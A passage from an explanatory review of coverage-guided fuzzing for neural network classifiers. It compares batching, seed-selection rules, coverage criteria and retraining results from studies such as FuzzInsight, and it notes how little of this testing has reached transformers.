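Batching made the fuzzer 5 to 40 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest batches. The batched version also found more errors, although it had one minute for a whole batch and the single-input version had one minute for each image. The single-input version used a fixed step size, so batching may not explain all the extra errors. Zhang and Sui didn't run TensorFuzz, saying that its input format was incompatible and its code was unmaintained.

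With the time limit fixed at one minute, the number of errors per image fell as the batch grew from 10 to 50 and then to 99 or more, because each image went through fewer rounds of mutation.

The batch fuzzer runs roughly 500 mutants per second on CIFAR-100 and tracks neuron coverage for all of them. FuzzInsight needed 9.6 seconds per iteration with neuron coverage on the same dataset. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because FuzzInsight makes several mutants per iteration and ran on an older graphics card with a different network. But the large gap suggests that tracking neuron coverage doesn't have to be nearly as slow as it was in FuzzInsight.

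Every version of the fuzzer reached 100% neuron coverage on the traffic signs, after which even a fast coverage check could no longer affect which mutants it kept. The batch version still found about four times as many errors as the single-input version, which Zhang and Sui attribute mainly to speed.

### Saving time is not saving queries

Class dispersion reduces the work that follows each query, but not the number of queries. It helps a tester who runs the model on their own computer, but not one who pays a remote service for each query.

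The late-layer criteria add queries at the start, because the tester has to run the training images through the model. FuzzInsight's training sets contained between 35,610 and 62,268 images, so this step alone would take more than the 30,000 queries that BET used on one image. Running only a sample of the training images would take fewer queries but make the centres less accurate.

Afterwards, the criteria differ in how much storage they need. For CIFAR-100, with 40,000 training images and 100 logits, class dispersion needs 100 centres of 100 numbers each, or 10,000 in total. Mahalanobis surprise adds a 100 × 100 matrix for each class, about a million numbers. Likelihood surprise compares a mutant with the training vectors themselves, which contain four million numbers if the tester keeps them all.

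A tester who sees every class's probability could calculate all of these from log-probabilities. But many people who test a model through a remote service don't have its training data. TensorFuzz's distance rule doesn't need training data, but Vekariya and colleagues didn't include it among their seven criteria, so their running times don't show how much computing time it would take.

### How many seeds the fuzzer used

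FuzzInsight starts from every test image that the network classifies correctly, between 7,400 and 24,166 images per dataset. Vekariya and colleagues count a starting image as used if the fuzzer finds at least one error among its descendants. Their own seed rule, equalized sampling, used 78% of the starting images on average, compared with 65% for DeepHunter's rule and 7% for TensorFuzz's.

The figure for TensorFuzz is low because it mostly picks recent seeds. Under the reservoir rule, only one pick in six can select a starting image from farther back, so 15,000 iterations give about 2,500 chances to do so. SVHN has 24,166 starting images, so these picks could cover at most about 10% of them. The actual figure was about 4%, because some random picks fall on mutants and some starting images never produce an error.

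Equalized sampling skips a starting image once the fuzzer has mutated it and its descendants more than 100 times. This limit can't be the only cause of the high figure, since the fuzzer could spend all 15,000 iterations on about 150 images without exceeding it. Setting the limit anywhere from 50 to 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point. Equalized sampling also goes through the queue in order, which probably matters more.

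The number of iterations also limits these figures. DeepHunter's rule and equalized sampling both used about 48% of the starting images on SVHN. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of the other images didn't trigger new coverage. But if each iteration picks one seed, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 images.

Picking starting images uniformly at random would reach about 46% of them on SVHN and 70% on average over the four datasets. In practice the percentages would be somewhat lower, because random selection would also pick mutants and some images would produce no errors. The average is still close enough to DeepHunter's 65% that uniform choice should have been one of the rules tested.

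### Retraining on the errors

Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the errors found with one criterion and tested it on errors found with the others. Average accuracy on these held-out errors rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. The gains ranged from 61.5 percentage points on SVHN to 86.8 on MNIST. Accuracy on the original test images fell by an average of 0.37 points.

The fuzzer saves only images that the original network gets wrong, so the starting accuracy had to be close to zero, which partly explains the large gains. The held-out errors are also closely related to the training data, because both come from the same fuzzer, with the same mutations and starting images. With equalized sampling, up to 99% of the CIFAR-100 starting images led to errors, so for most held-out errors the retrained network has probably seen another altered copy of the same photograph. The experiment shows that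 the network learned to handle these changes on these images. Testing it on new photographs, with kinds of change that the fuzzer didn't use, would show how far the improvement extends.

The original test set isn't independent either, because the seeds were images from it that the network already classified correctly. Training on altered copies of them probably helps the network keep classifying them correctly. This can't fully explain the result on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the original images rose by 3.4 points with equalized sampling. For accuracy to rise, the network had to get other images right as well.

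On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on held-out errors by 84 points with equalized seed sampling, 77 with DeepHunter's seed rule and only 24 with TensorFuzz's. Retraining on the errors from TensorFuzz's rule also lowered accuracy on the original images by 43 points, which could well be because the training set was made from few photographs. But fewer starting photographs also mean less overlap with the test images, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using more seeds.

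### Seven criteria with nearly the same result

The choice of coverage criterion made little difference to the retraining gains. It also made little difference to the coverage reached, even under the criterion that guided the search. The table shows the coverage of the errors that each run collected:

| Dataset | Neuron coverage: guided by itself / by class dispersion | k-multisection: guided by itself / by class dispersion |
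|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 74.6% / 75.8% | 80.2% / 80.9% |
| SVHN | 76.5% / 81.1% | 85.2% / 88.7% |
| GTSRB | 81.8% / 85.6% | 84.8% / 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 66.2% | 75.8% / 79.8% |

On all four datasets, guiding the fuzzer by class dispersion produced more neuron coverage than guiding it by neuron coverage, and more k-multisection coverage than guiding it by k-multisection coverage. This may be because a mutant can nearly always move a little farther from its class centre, while few new mutants add neuron coverage once most neurons have fired. Runs that collect more errors also tend to cover more neurons, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the number of errors.

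Vekariya and colleagues recommend the late-layer criteria because they give similar results in less time. The results are good evidence against running k-multisection coverage for days when a two-hour run does as well. But if seven different rules for keeping mutants lead to nearly the same improvement, the mutations and the spread of seeds may account for most of it, and the fuzzer may not need a criterion at all. All 84 set-ups used coverage guidance, so the results don't show whether even the two-hour run benefits from its criterion.

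### Which models these methods have reached

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Of the 89 papers in Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey, 50 tested a LeNet model, 44 a VGG and 41 a ResNet. Sixty-four papers used MNIST, and far fewer used text, audio or tabular data.

Researchers have designed some criteria for other architectures. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, DeepStellar groups the hidden states into fewer abstract states and counts the abstract states and transitions that the tests visit. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, some criteria count the combinations of situation and action that the tests cover.

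The survey lists only one criterion designed for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. This criterion, MNCOVER, takes the range of values that each neuron in the attention layers produced during training, divides it into sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. It ignores words and word pairs that matter little to the result. Guo and colleagues describe coverage-guided testing of GPT-style language models as largely unexplored, and it is also largely unexplored for vision transformers and networks that process graphs.

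Large models produce billions of activations, so tracking each neuron would take far more time and memory than it does on VGG-16. Class dispersion avoids this tracking but needs a correct class for every input, which an open-ended text prompt doesn't have. Errors are also harder to define in generated text, so testers often use general quality scores instead. TensorFuzz's distance rule doesn't need classes, and Odena and Goodfellow had already used it on a small language model.
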